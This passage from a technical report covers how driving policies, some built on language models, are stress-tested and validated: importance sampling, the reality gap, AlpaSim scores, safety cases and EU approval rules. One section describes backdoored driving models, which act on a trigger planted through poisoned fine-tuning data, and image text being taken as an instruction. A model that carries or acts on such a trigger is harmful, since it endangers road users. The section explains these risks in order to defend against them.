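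- −log(1 + M) for each step before the end, where M measures how unusual the chosen movements and sensor errors are
- 0 when the car hits a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian if the run ends without a collision

The large penalty pushes the search towards a collision, and the distance term rewards near misses along the way. The smaller penalty for unusual events steers the search towards more plausible scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out a little early rather than one sprinting sideways while every sensor fails.

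Koren and colleagues tested a simulated car that they knew ignored anyone not yet on the road. Both search algorithms they tried exploited this weakness. Reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulator steps.

Such a search takes a long time with a slow language model. The tree search used 2,000 iterations of up to 100 steps, so it could require 200,000 driving decisions. These would take more than 11 days at DiLu's 5 seconds per decision, compared with about 9 hours at 160 milliseconds. If the model samples its answers, the tester also has to fix its random seed, because replaying the same events might not reproduce the failure otherwise.

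Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reported that the original method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same type of failure. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced more varied failures. The search still returns only a collection of failures, with no estimate of how often they happen. Finding no failures doesn't establish that the policy is safe, because the search may have been poor.

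Lee also describes a differential version, which searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. A developer could use it to compare a driving model with and without a new adapter.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for this when calculating the failure rate. Let P(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in normal traffic, q(*x*) its probability in the test, and I(*x*) equal 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The estimate from *n* test scenarios is

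crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σ I(*x*ᵢ) × P(*x*ᵢ)/q(*x*ᵢ)

Each crash in the test has a weight of P/q, where P is the scenario's probability in traffic and q is its probability in the test. If a scenario is 1,000 times as common in the test as in traffic, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the policy crashes in 20% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 2 in 100,000 drives, so 1,000 ordinary test drives would almost certainly include no crash. A tester instead runs 1,000 drives with a sharp cut-in on half of them and observes 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

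100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002

This is 2 crashes in 100,000 drives, the correct answer. Reaching the same precision with ordinary drives would take about 5.6 million of them.

The method works less well if the tester has overlooked another cause of crashes. Suppose the policy also crashes on one in 100,000 ordinary drives, which raises the true rate to 3 in 100,000. The test includes only 500 ordinary drives, so it will almost certainly miss this failure and give an estimate of 2 in 100,000. In the rare test that includes such a crash, the crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly 200 in 100,000. The average over many tests would be correct, but nearly every individual test would give too low a figure. If the test leaves out a type of scenario completely, even the average is wrong.

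### Dense reinforcement learning

In the example, the tester already knew that cut-ins were dangerous. In real traffic, many vehicles interact over many seconds, and it is hard to know which behaviour to make more common. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Most of the simulated vehicles drive normally, but at certain moments the network makes one of them more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre. The software records the probabilities, so it can reweight any crash that follows.

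Training such a network is difficult because most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the rest together. In one experiment, where the only aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

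A driving system without a language model crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs on 400 m stretches of a simulated two-lane motorway with normal traffic. In adversarial traffic, it crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times as often. After the adversarial results were reweighted to reflect normal traffic, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within the precision of the test. Reaching a set precision took 190 million runs in normal traffic, enough for about 30 crashes, and an average of 91,000 runs in adversarial traffic.

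Feng and colleagues also used the method with a real car on two test tracks. The car drove on an empty track while its software received the positions of simulated vehicles, so collisions with them caused no damage.

One way of training the network produced crash estimates that were too low, even though the number of crashes during training kept rising. Feng and colleagues could detect this because they had also simulated more than 200 million runs in normal traffic. A developer who uses the method to avoid running that many simulations would not have those results for comparison. The developer could instead check the method on a weaker policy, which crashes often enough to measure its crash rate directly with fewer runs.

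Later work from the same university used dangerous scenarios for training as well as testing. The University of Michigan's July 2026 news release *Self-Driving Cars* reports a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at the Mcity test track after training on both crashes and near misses. Near misses are useful partly because they are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulation. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training a model to fix one failure later leads to another. Developers therefore need to repeat the whole test with new scenarios after such training.

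### When the traffic model is wrong

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because its expected value equals the crash rate in their simulation of normal traffic. They built that simulation from recordings of human driving, but any error in the simulation carries over into the estimate.

In the cut-in example, suppose the car will operate in a city where sharp cut-ins happen on one drive in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000. The true crash rate is then 10 in 100,000, but the test still gives 2. Running more tests narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. If cut-ins in the city also happen at shorter distances than in the simulator, the 20% crash rate per cut-in is wrong too.

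How often a scenario occurs can depend on the driving policy. A cautious car that keeps a large gap gives other drivers more room to cut in, so recordings of human drivers may understate how often others will cut in front of it.

Developers can reduce the problem by publishing results for each type of scenario along with the total. Anyone with better traffic data could then combine the 20% crash rate with a new estimate of how often the scenario occurs, without repeating the tests. This does not help with situations that nobody thought to include.

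### An adapter that passed the ordinary test

*To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example of a dangerous change that ordinary tests missed. The study compared several LoRA adapters for a diffusion planner without a language model, including one trained on a reward for progress, comfort and safety. On 500 ordinary scenes from a Japanese suburb, neither the original planner nor the version with this adapter broke any of the hard safety limits on collisions, time to collision and leaving the route.

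With no failures in 500 scenes, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. But none of the 400 scenes the researchers checked from this area contained another active road user, so the test provided almost no evidence about driving near other vehicles.

They then added one simulated vehicle to each of 200 scenes and moved it according to 54 scripts. In 42 scripts the vehicle cut in front of the car, in 8 it left the car's lane, and in 4 it braked as hard as physically possible. The table shows the share of plans that led to a collision and, for ordinary scenes, the share that broke a comfort limit.

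| Planner | Cut-in | Leaving the lane | Hard braking | Uncomfortable in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 17.0% | 0.2% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| Reward-trained adapter | 39.8% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 81.4% |
| Same adapter, switched off in one layer | 27.4% | 0.7% | 59.1% | 7.4% |
| Adapter trained on preferences and imitation | 18.5% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 0.0% |

The reward-trained adapter more than doubled collisions in cut-ins. Its reward included a collision penalty, but this would have had little effect if the training scenes also lacked other vehicles. The comfort results showed a problem with this adapter but did not indicate that it would hit more cars.

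The percentages are not road crash rates, because the added vehicle followed a fixed path without reacting, and the software checked a single plan using a simple approximation of the vehicles' shapes. Li and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare planners. The comparison is fairly convincing because every planner faced the same scenes and scripts, which also removes much of the random variation between them.

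Adding 500 dangerous examples to the fourth planner's training data lowered its collision rate from 18.5% to 17.1% in cut-ins and from 53.5% to 51.1% in hard braking. The examples used different scenes from the test but came from the same 54 scripts, so even these small gains may not extend to other manoeuvres.

The experiment shows that an adapter can make a planner more dangerous without changing its result in an ordinary safety test. The planner had no language model, but this possibility doesn't depend on that. The experiment doesn't show, however, that adapters in language models have the same effect.

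### Failures specific to language models

A policy that accepts instructions can fail because of their wording, as SimLingo sometimes did. In Jev-AD, Jev first converts the passenger's request into a standard form, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic". When Qu and colleagues gave the driving step only the original words, the car fulfilled 65% of requests instead of 90%, mainly because of paraphrases and requests in Chinese. Identical wording can also produce different results. When they gave GPT-6 Luna the same commands three times, its interpretation changed for 8.7% of the commands.

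Testing every possible wording is impossible, and a small sample gives little information about rare ones. Jev blocked all 23 unsafe requests in Qu and colleagues' test set. The zero-failure bound on its failure rate is about 12%, and it applies only if the requests are a random sample of the unsafe things passengers would say. The researchers wrote the set themselves and did not test more deliberate attempts to mislead the system.

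A vision-language model can also read text in camera images, and it may treat the word "STOP" in an advertisement on the back of a bus as an instruction, though a human driver knows it is not a road sign. Tests without images cannot reveal this failure. In a simulator that renders images, a tester can run the same scene with and without the text and check whether the driving changes.

Someone may also cause a failure deliberately. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, describes manipulated images and instructions, and harmful examples hidden in training data. Developers often fine-tune these models on demonstrations from many sources, some of them unchecked. Harmful examples can teach a model a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the model otherwise drives normally.

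Ordinary tests are very unlikely to include the trigger. A million runs without the trigger and without a failure would put the failure rate in similar scenes below about 3 in a million, but would provide no evidence about what happens when the trigger appears. Importance sampling does not solve this, because its weights depend on how often a situation occurs in normal traffic. An attacker can choose when and where the trigger appears, and could present it to many cars running the same model at once.

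Developers therefore need evidence other than driving scores. They can record where each dataset, base model and adapter came from, and restrict who can change them. A differential search might find scenes where an adapter unexpectedly changes the driving, but it could miss the trigger. A separate safety check that does not use the language model can block some unsafe actions, whatever their cause.

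## How well simulated results carry over to real roads

Importance sampling can give a precise crash rate, but only for the simulator. The difference between a policy's behavior in simulation and its behavior in the physical vehicle is called the reality gap. Some of its causes affect language models more than other planners.

### Where the gap comes from

Simulated camera images differ from real ones in lighting, texture and noise. A vision-language model can use details that many planners don't, such as the words on a temporary road sign, so a simulator that blurs small text removes information the model would have on the road. Unfamiliar images can also affect the model's written reasoning, which may be why Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in CARLA mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. A policy that receives only text avoids this problem, but on a real car it depends on a perception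 system that the simulator left out.

The simulated car may also grip, brake or steer differently from the real one. A model that outputs throttle and steering values has to account for how the car responds, while a model that only outputs "slow down" leaves the details to a controller, which can cause failures of its own. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted openpilot, a driver-assistance model that people already use on real roads and that contains no language model. When the adapted model's plans went straight to the controller in AlpaSim, the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes. If a plan demanded more braking than the brakes could deliver, the controller steered instead. With extra software that converted the plans first, the car never spun, and its score rose from 0.79 to 0.91 out of 1.

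Other road users are harder to simulate than the car the model drives. Real drivers slow down to let someone in, hesitate or change their minds. General knowledge about people might help a language model in such situations, but a simulation that replays recorded traffic can't show this because the other vehicles don't react to what the model does.

Timing affects how well results carry over because many simulators pause while the model computes. On a workstation graphics card, *Alpamayo-R1* needs 29 ms for a trajectory without written reasoning and 99 ms with 40 tokens of it, so an 80-token explanation would take the total to about 170 ms. If unusual scenes lead to longer explanations, the car reacts most slowly when it has the least time. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on speeding up driving VLAs, reports cutting one AlpaSim step from 1,150 to 463 ms, including image rendering. At the ten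 decisions per simulated second used in AlpaSim's public competition, even the faster version would run at about a fifth of real speed.

Even a perfect simulator can run the wrong tests, so the choice of scenarios is a separate problem. Scenes built from recordings contain only what the recording cars encountered, which rarely includes hazards such as a truck about to lose its cargo. Tests of policies that accept instructions also need a realistic sample of passengers' requests.

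### One small car tested in four ways

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and physical tests of the same car. They used a Donkey Car, a small vehicle with a camera and a depth sensor, on indoor tracks a few metres across. It had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. They tested it in four ways:

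- In software simulation, both the car and the sensor data are virtual.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves, but the driving software receives simulated sensor data that match its position.
- In mixed reality, the real car moves and uses its own sensors, and software inserts virtual obstacles into the sensor data.
- In physical testing, the car, the sensor data and the obstacles are all real.

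The car ran two driving systems, neither of which used a language model. One was a neural network, trained on real laps, that steered from camera images. The other found obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. Neither system failed in any mode when the obstacles were on straight sections. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track in two harder tests. The first test had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and the second took place in an unfamiliar room.

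| Test and driving system | Physical | Software | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles at a bend, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles at a bend, depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| New room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

In software simulation, the camera system failed at the bend, where the real car succeeded, and succeeded in the new room, where the real car failed. Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as physical tests in every row.

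Lambertenghi and colleagues also measured how closely the car's paths matched, using the Fréchet distance, which compares two paths point by point in the order of travel. At the bend, the camera system's path was 3.25 m from the physical one in software simulation, 3.55 m in vehicle-in-the-loop testing and 0.30 m in mixed reality.

Further tests separated the causes. Given identical throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and it turned left with a radius 45% too small. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these errors, as expected, since the same physical car does the driving. It did little to help the camera system because the images were still artificial. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

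The depth-sensor system's failures came from perception. When the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car's failures at the bend dropped from 4 of 8 runs to none. Many tests of text-based driving policies supply perfect object positions, and this result is direct evidence that doing so can hide failures that occur on a real vehicle.

Lambertenghi and colleagues say the small number of runs, the toy-sized car and the simulator's fairly simple graphics may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. Mixed reality still needs a real car and precise tracking, and its virtual obstacles matched real ones less closely as distance increased. With two obstacles, the virtual and real outlines in the image overlapped by 75% at 40 cm but only 29% at 160 cm.

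### How AlpaSim rebuilds a recorded drive

Neural reconstruction is meant to narrow the gap between simulated and real sensor images by building the simulated scene from a real drive. AlpaSim uses 3D Gaussian splatting, according to *OPTED* (2026). The software represents the street as a huge number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs, and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until pictures drawn from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. It can then draw the street from positions the camera was never in.

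In the closed-loop tests of Alpamayo-R1, a model predictive controller followed each planned trajectory, and a simplified motion model computed the car's position for the next images. Other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements.

Replayed traffic is realistic only while the ego vehicle stays close to what the human driver did. If the ego vehicle reaches a junction two seconds early, a crossing car that would have braked in reality drives into it at full speed. In Gao, Liu and colleagues' tests, the final policy was ahead of the human driver in 31 of the 35 at-fault front collisions for which they knew the human's timing, by a median of 2.0 seconds. Some of these collisions were probably real failures to give way, but others may have happened only because the replayed car could not brake. If the ego vehicle stops correctly but sets off late, a replayed vehicle may hit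 it from behind.

The rules for assigning blame are also crude. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), which evaluates models on 913 public AlpaSim scenes, counts every collision at the front or side of the ego vehicle as the policy's fault. The policy is therefore blamed when a replayed car drives into its side, but not when it brakes for no reason and a car hits it from behind. In *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, NVIDIA announced a learned traffic model whose vehicles react to the ego vehicle. This should reduce errors from replayed traffic, but the results will depend on how realistically the simulated vehicles drive.

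The simulated images become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded path, since the cameras did not record the far side of a parked van or the next street. The Alpamayo-R1 tests therefore excluded any event that occurred more than 4 m from the path. The 2026 AlpaSim competition gave a score of zero to a car that strayed 4 m or more from its route, so a departure that counted as a failure there could be left out of the Alpamayo-R1 results. FlashDrive reports maximum distances from the recorded path of 20.0 m for the original model and 22.4 m for the faster version. At such distances, the models may sometimes have been responding to faulty images.

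This is especially limiting for policies that accept instructions. A distance of 4 m leaves room to change lanes, but not to turn left where the recorded car went straight. Each reconstructed scene can therefore test only a few alternatives to what the human driver did.

The scoring software can also contain errors. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists several that the organisers fixed during the competition. In some scenes, the software reported violations even when a car followed the recorded human path. Another error produced false reports that cars had left their route, and the organisers rescored all existing entries in October. Scoring the recorded human drive is an easy way to find errors like the first one.

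### What a score of 1.50 means

NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13 for Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 reconstructed scenes, but its announcement does not define the score. The Alpamayo-R1 paper defines it as the average distance in kilometres between events, meaning the car leaves the road or comes too close to another road user. The simulation stops at the first event. An "at fault" version of the score ignores close encounters from behind. If NVIDIA used either definition for Alpamayo 2 Super, the model drove an average of 1.5 km per event.

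If each scene lasts 20 seconds and the car averages 10 m/s, a complete run covers 200 m, and a score of 1.50 means that roughly one scene in eight ended in an event. NVIDIA presents the scenes as rare and difficult, so this rate does not estimate how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic.

Readers cannot compare scores from different papers without knowing exactly how each score is defined and which scenes it covers. NVIDIA reports a score of 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, while *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports 0.23 for Alpamayo 1.5 when all events count and 0.45 when only at-fault events do. In *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues report 0.61 for Alpamayo 1.5 on 433 scenes, but they use a scale from 0 to 1 that does not measure kilometres.

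Whether the score counts all events or only at-fault ones can also change the conclusion. In the Alpamayo-R1 tests on 75 difficult scenes, training the model to write reasoning raised the score for all events from 0.38 to 0.50. The at-fault score rose only from 0.86 to 0.87, an increase far smaller than its margin of error.

A policy can also score well by driving very little. Qwen-Drive-1.0's developers cite DriveWAM, which had a higher at-fault score than Alpamayo 1.5 (0.53 against 0.45) but made only 35% of the possible progress along its routes. The score divides distance by the number of events, so a car that covers half the distance with a quarter of the events doubles its score.

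Alpamayo 2 Super beat Alpamayo 1.5 Nano by 0.13, which is less than the combined uncertainty of the two scores, about 0.16. A scene-by-scene comparison might settle which model is better, since the same scenes are hard for both. In the open-loop test, their average errors were 0.911 and 0.916 m, a difference of half a centimetre.

Those open-loop errors could not show whether the car would leave the road or come too close to another vehicle. AlpaSim can, but NVIDIA notes that it simulates how other drivers might respond, for example to a lane change, only if the tester uses traffic that reacts.

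Neither test measures whether the model runs fast enough for use in a car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports that the company tested the model only on one H100, a data-centre processor, where it used about 72 GB of memory. Smaller models distilled from it would need their own comparison of simulated and real-road results.

### Combining real drives with simulated copies

A simulator does not have to be accurate to be useful if its errors are consistent. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use this to get more information from a small number of real drives. Their method has three steps:

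1. Test the policy on *n* real drives and record a measurement *F* for each, such as the closest distance to another vehicle.
2. Simulate the same *n* drives and record the same measurement, *G*.
3. Run *k* further simulations of other scenes from the same kind of driving and record *G*′.

The estimate of the real average is

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ (*F*ᵢ − β*G*ᵢ) + (1/*k*) Σ β*G*′ⱼ

This is a standard statistical method called control variates. It starts with the average of the real drives and corrects it by β times the difference between two simulated averages, one from simulated copies of those drives and one from a larger set of simulations. If the copies were harder than the larger set, the real drives were probably harder than usual too, and the correction accounts for this. A simulator that always reports distances 1 m too long causes no error, because the extra metre cancels out when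 one simulated average is subtracted from the other.

The best value of β is *k*/(*k* + *n*) × Cov(*G*, *F*)/Var(*G*), and the variance of the estimate is then

variance = (Var(*F*)/*n*) × (1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*))

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated measurements. Suppose a developer has 100 real drives, 900 extra simulations and a squared correlation ρ² of 0.5. The last factor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the variance falls by 45%. The developer would need about 182 real drives to get the same precision without simulation. Even with unlimited simulations, the factor cannot fall below 0.5, which makes 100 real drives worth at most 200.

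In this example, suppose the closest distance averages 9.0 m in the real drives, 9.6 m in their simulated copies and 10.4 m in the 900 other simulations. If the real and simulated distances have the same standard deviation, β is 0.9 × √0.5 = 0.64. The corrected estimate is 9.0 + 0.64 × (10.4 − 9.6) = 9.5 m. If the standard deviation is 5 m, the correction reduces the standard error from 0.50 m to 0.37 m.

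Luo and colleagues tested the method with recordings of real driving and a neural reconstruction simulator. They used 138 real drives through intersections with 781 extra simulations, and 75 real drives on curvy roads with 423 extra simulations. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre. The correlations were all above 0.9, and the variance fell by 69.5% to 82.9%, though one of the four reductions, 74.3%, does not match the variances printed beside it. For the closest distance at intersections, the 138 real drives with simulation gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone would have. The estimate changed from 10.6 to 9.6 m.

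The paper does not describe the driving policy, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well for a language model. If a model samples its answers at random, the real drive and its simulated copy can turn out differently in the same scene, which lowers the correlation. When the correlation is low, the simulations help little. In another experiment, on how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%.

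Luo and colleagues also stress that their method estimates averages and may miss rare dangers. If none of the 138 real drives includes a collision, *F* is zero for every drive, so there is no variation between drives for the simulations to predict. The formula then returns a collision rate of zero, with zero variance, however many collisions occur in the simulator. The method is therefore useful for frequent measurements, such as following distance, but cannot replace the miles of real driving needed to measure crash rates.

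### Language models in physical vehicles

Published physical tests of language-model policies cover very different vehicles and tasks. In *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a remote-controlled car in a corridor and kept its speed below 10 mph. A small neural network on an iPhone steered the car, and a vision-language model regularly sent the network commands to go left, right or down the middle. The network had trained only with a single traffic cone, but the test course had several cones and bins in a zigzag.

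The researchers counted a run as a success if the car passed all the cones without hitting a cone or the wall, and they repeated the test 30 times. They report that the language model's instructions helped the car on courses unlike those in its training data. The four language models they tried took an average of 5.9 to 7.8 seconds to answer, so even at a walking pace of 1 m/s the car would travel at least about 6 m before a new instruction arrived. That delay is workable in an empty corridor with stationary obstacles. Even if all 30 runs succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

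Talk2Drive, a system from Purdue University, was tested in a full-size car. Its language model turned spoken requests such as "drive faster" into settings for conventional driving software, and the researchers measured how often the person behind the wheel took over. Because the conventional software did the driving, the experiment mainly tested whether the system understood what passengers wanted.

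Alpamayo-R1 is closer to a complete driving policy. NVIDIA tested it in a car on city streets and reports that the car handled complex situations without human intervention. In the published example, the car stops at a red light and turns when the light changes. The paper does not report the distance driven, the number of trips, the weather conditions or the safety driver's role.

Interpreting a test without interventions requires knowing how far the car drove. If it drove 30 km, for example, the true rate could still be as high as one intervention every 10 km, using the usual 95% bound. NVIDIA concludes from the road tests that improvements in simulation carry over to real driving. To establish that, it would have to drive an earlier and an improved version on similar roads and show that the improved one did better.

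### Ranking policies, predicting failure rates and finding failures

Developers use simulators for three purposes, and each needs its own evidence. To choose between two adapters, for example, a developer only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. In the small-car experiment, software simulation ranked two systems incorrectly at the bend. The camera system did better than the depth-sensor system on the real car but worse in software simulation. Mixed reality ranked them correctly.

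The available comparisons for language-model policies are mostly between one simulator and another. Alpamayo 1.5 scores 0.61 in AlpaSim, and UniAD, which has no language model, scores 0.12. In HUGSIM, another simulator that uses neural reconstruction, both score 0.33. The two simulators use different scenes and scoring rules, and Alpamayo's training data resemble AlpaSim's scenes. A developer still cannot tell from these results how the two policies would compare on a real road. AutoVLA's results also depend on the test. It scores 89.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM but 0.185 out of 1 in AlpaSim, where it received zero in 299 of 433 scenes.

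Predicting an absolute failure rate is much harder, because every part of the simulation has to be right, including how often each situation occurs. The unmodified openpilot model scored zero in 247 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes, although people use it on real roads every day. The model cannot turn at junctions and had never trained on AlpaSim's images, and in normal use a driver supervises it. Its simulated failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it fails in the situations it was built for.

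A developer can check a predicted failure rate only by measuring the real one. This is practical for frequent events such as hard braking, but measuring the rate of deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Accurate predictions of hard braking would make the simulator more credible, but they would not show that its crash rate is correct, since crashes often involve rare situations that the simulator may get wrong.

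Whether simulation finds real failures is the easiest of the three to check, because a developer can repeat each simulated failure on a test track. In the small-car experiment, software simulation produced five failures at the bend that did not happen with the real car, and it missed all seven of the real car's failures in the two harder tests. Mixed reality reproduced the depth-sensor system's collisions at the same place. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore suggest using software simulation to search for failures and then repeating the important ones with a real vehicle.

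A simulated failure that also happens on a test track is useful even if the simulator is wrong about everything else. But one successful track run does not prove that a simulated failure was false, especially if the language model samples its answers and so may act differently each time. A car that fails in 30% of attempts will still pass five in a row 17% of the time.

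## What regulators and developers require before deployment

A developer has to decide whether a policy is safe enough to deploy, using evidence such as its simulated score, its failures on a test track and the distance it has driven under supervision. Regulators increasingly ask developers to justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

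### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claim in a safety case might be that a car will injure people no more often than human drivers do on the same streets. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and research papers on driving policies usually leave it out. A result of no collisions in 10,000 simulated runs supports a claim about real streets only if the runs cover the situations found there, the simulator is accurate enough in those situations, and the car runs the same software that was tested. Each of these conditions becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

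Every claim in the safety case applies only within the operational design domain. A developer who has never tested in snow can exclude snow from the domain, but then has to show that the car recognises snow and stops safely. After release, the developer monitors the fleet to check whether the assumptions in the safety case hold. If the safety case assumes one sharp cut-in per 10,000 trips and the fleet meets five, the developer has to redo the calculation.

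As an example, take an imaginary shuttle that carries passengers at up to 50 km/h in one mapped district, by day and without snow. A VLA with 2 billion parameters drives it. The developer trained a rank-16 adapter on local recordings, merged it into the model and reduced the weights to 8 bits. A separate check can reject a trajectory, and a fallback then brakes. The main claims might look like this:

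| Claim | Main evidence | What simulation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its district and conditions, or stops safely | Road tests at the boundary and in changing weather | Many variations, if the simulated sensors are accurate enough |
| The sensors and software detect road users in time | Labelled recordings, track tests with dummies | Little, apart from a search for difficult cases |
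| The adapted policy drives safely in the listed situations | Closed-loop tests, with a sample repeated on a track | Most of the evidence |
| The check and the fallback stop dangerous proposals | Analysis of the code, deliberate faults, braking tests | Most of the fault tests, but not the real braking distance |
| The system responds in time | Measurements on the vehicle's computer, including the slowest cases | Nothing, unless that computer is connected to the simulator |
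| The car runs the software that passed the tests | Records of the base model, adapter, training data and final weights | Nothing |
| People suffer no more injuries than with human drivers | All of the above, supervised driving and reports from service | An estimate, with an error that the developer has to justify |

Strong evidence in one row does not make up for weak evidence in another. A million simulated runs of the policy are of little use if the cameras miss cyclists at dusk. Results for the base model don't establish how the shuttle will drive, because the adapter and the 8-bit weights both change the policy. If passengers can give spoken requests, the safety case needs a further claim that no request can make the shuttle drive dangerously. The model's written explanations are weak support for any of these claims, since the trajectory may not depend on them.

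### Three standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a language model treating the word "STOP" in an advertisement as an instruction. Developers following the standard look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic and software faults.

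UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case itself. It lists topics that the case must either address or give a reason for leaving out. It also calls for an independent assessment, and for developers to keep measuring after release whether the assumptions in the case still hold.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to the AI components of road vehicles. Developers have to set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. The data requirement is especially hard to meet for a language-based policy, because a car maker that downloads an open-weight model usually can't inspect the text and images used in pretraining. The car maker can document its own fine-tuning data and test the finished model, but neither step shows that the pretraining data suit the intended use.

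None of the three standards sets a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. A developer who follows all of them still has to persuade someone that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What EU law requires of a simulator

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of automated driving systems in driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two points, as well as automated parking. Approval tests can combine simulation, track tests and road tests, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests that fit the vehicle's operational design domain. These tests include merging at the end of a lane, a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, and a stationary obstacle that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves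 around it.

The regulation has a separate part on the credibility of simulation tools. It asks what the tool can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the system under test. The manufacturer has to document the answers in a "simulation handbook". Among other things, it must:

- compare simulated and real measurements, such as positions, speeds and the moment braking starts, and justify the difference it accepts
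- find the inputs that affect the results most
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where needed
- store every version of the simulator that produced certification data, and be able to trace each result to its version
- report how much the results of random models vary, and be able to repeat a run exactly

The authority reviews the handbook and may run physical tests to check it. The result is an "envelope" of conditions in which the simulator can support the approval. This approach makes sense for results like those from the small car on indoor tracks. Its simulator might qualify for obstacles on straight sections, where all the test methods agreed, but not for the bend, where software simulation gave the wrong result for both driving systems.

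The regulation does not prescribe how accurate a simulator must be. The manufacturer proposes the threshold, so the authority needs enough expertise to challenge one that is too lenient.

It does contain numerical requirements for driving. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold. The regulation's table of thresholds follows the formula

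TTC = *v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the closing speed, β is the braking rate (6 m/s² if all passengers are seated and belted), ρ is the 0.1 seconds allowed before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. Timing starts when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm inside the lane. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the threshold is 0.94 seconds.

A language-based policy could miss this threshold because of delay alone. If the car takes 175 ms to start braking, similar to the delay NVIDIA reports for Alpamayo 2 Edge, it needs 1.02 seconds. In the limiting case, it would hit the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 10 km/h. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in, so a good policy could anticipate the manoeuvre and brake earlier. If it doesn't, the car needs a faster braking system that doesn't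 wait for the language model.

The regulation also suggests an overall criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. To show at 95% confidence that a system meets this criterion from driving data alone, a developer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. No developer can drive that much before launch, so the safety case relies heavily on other evidence.

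After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay, and certain other problems, such as driving outside the operational design domain, within a month. It must also submit a yearly report showing that the system performs on the road as it did in the original assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), driverless vehicles have entered the market under a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The Commission has begun to lift this limit, starting with automated parking, where cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h.

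### The United Nations rules

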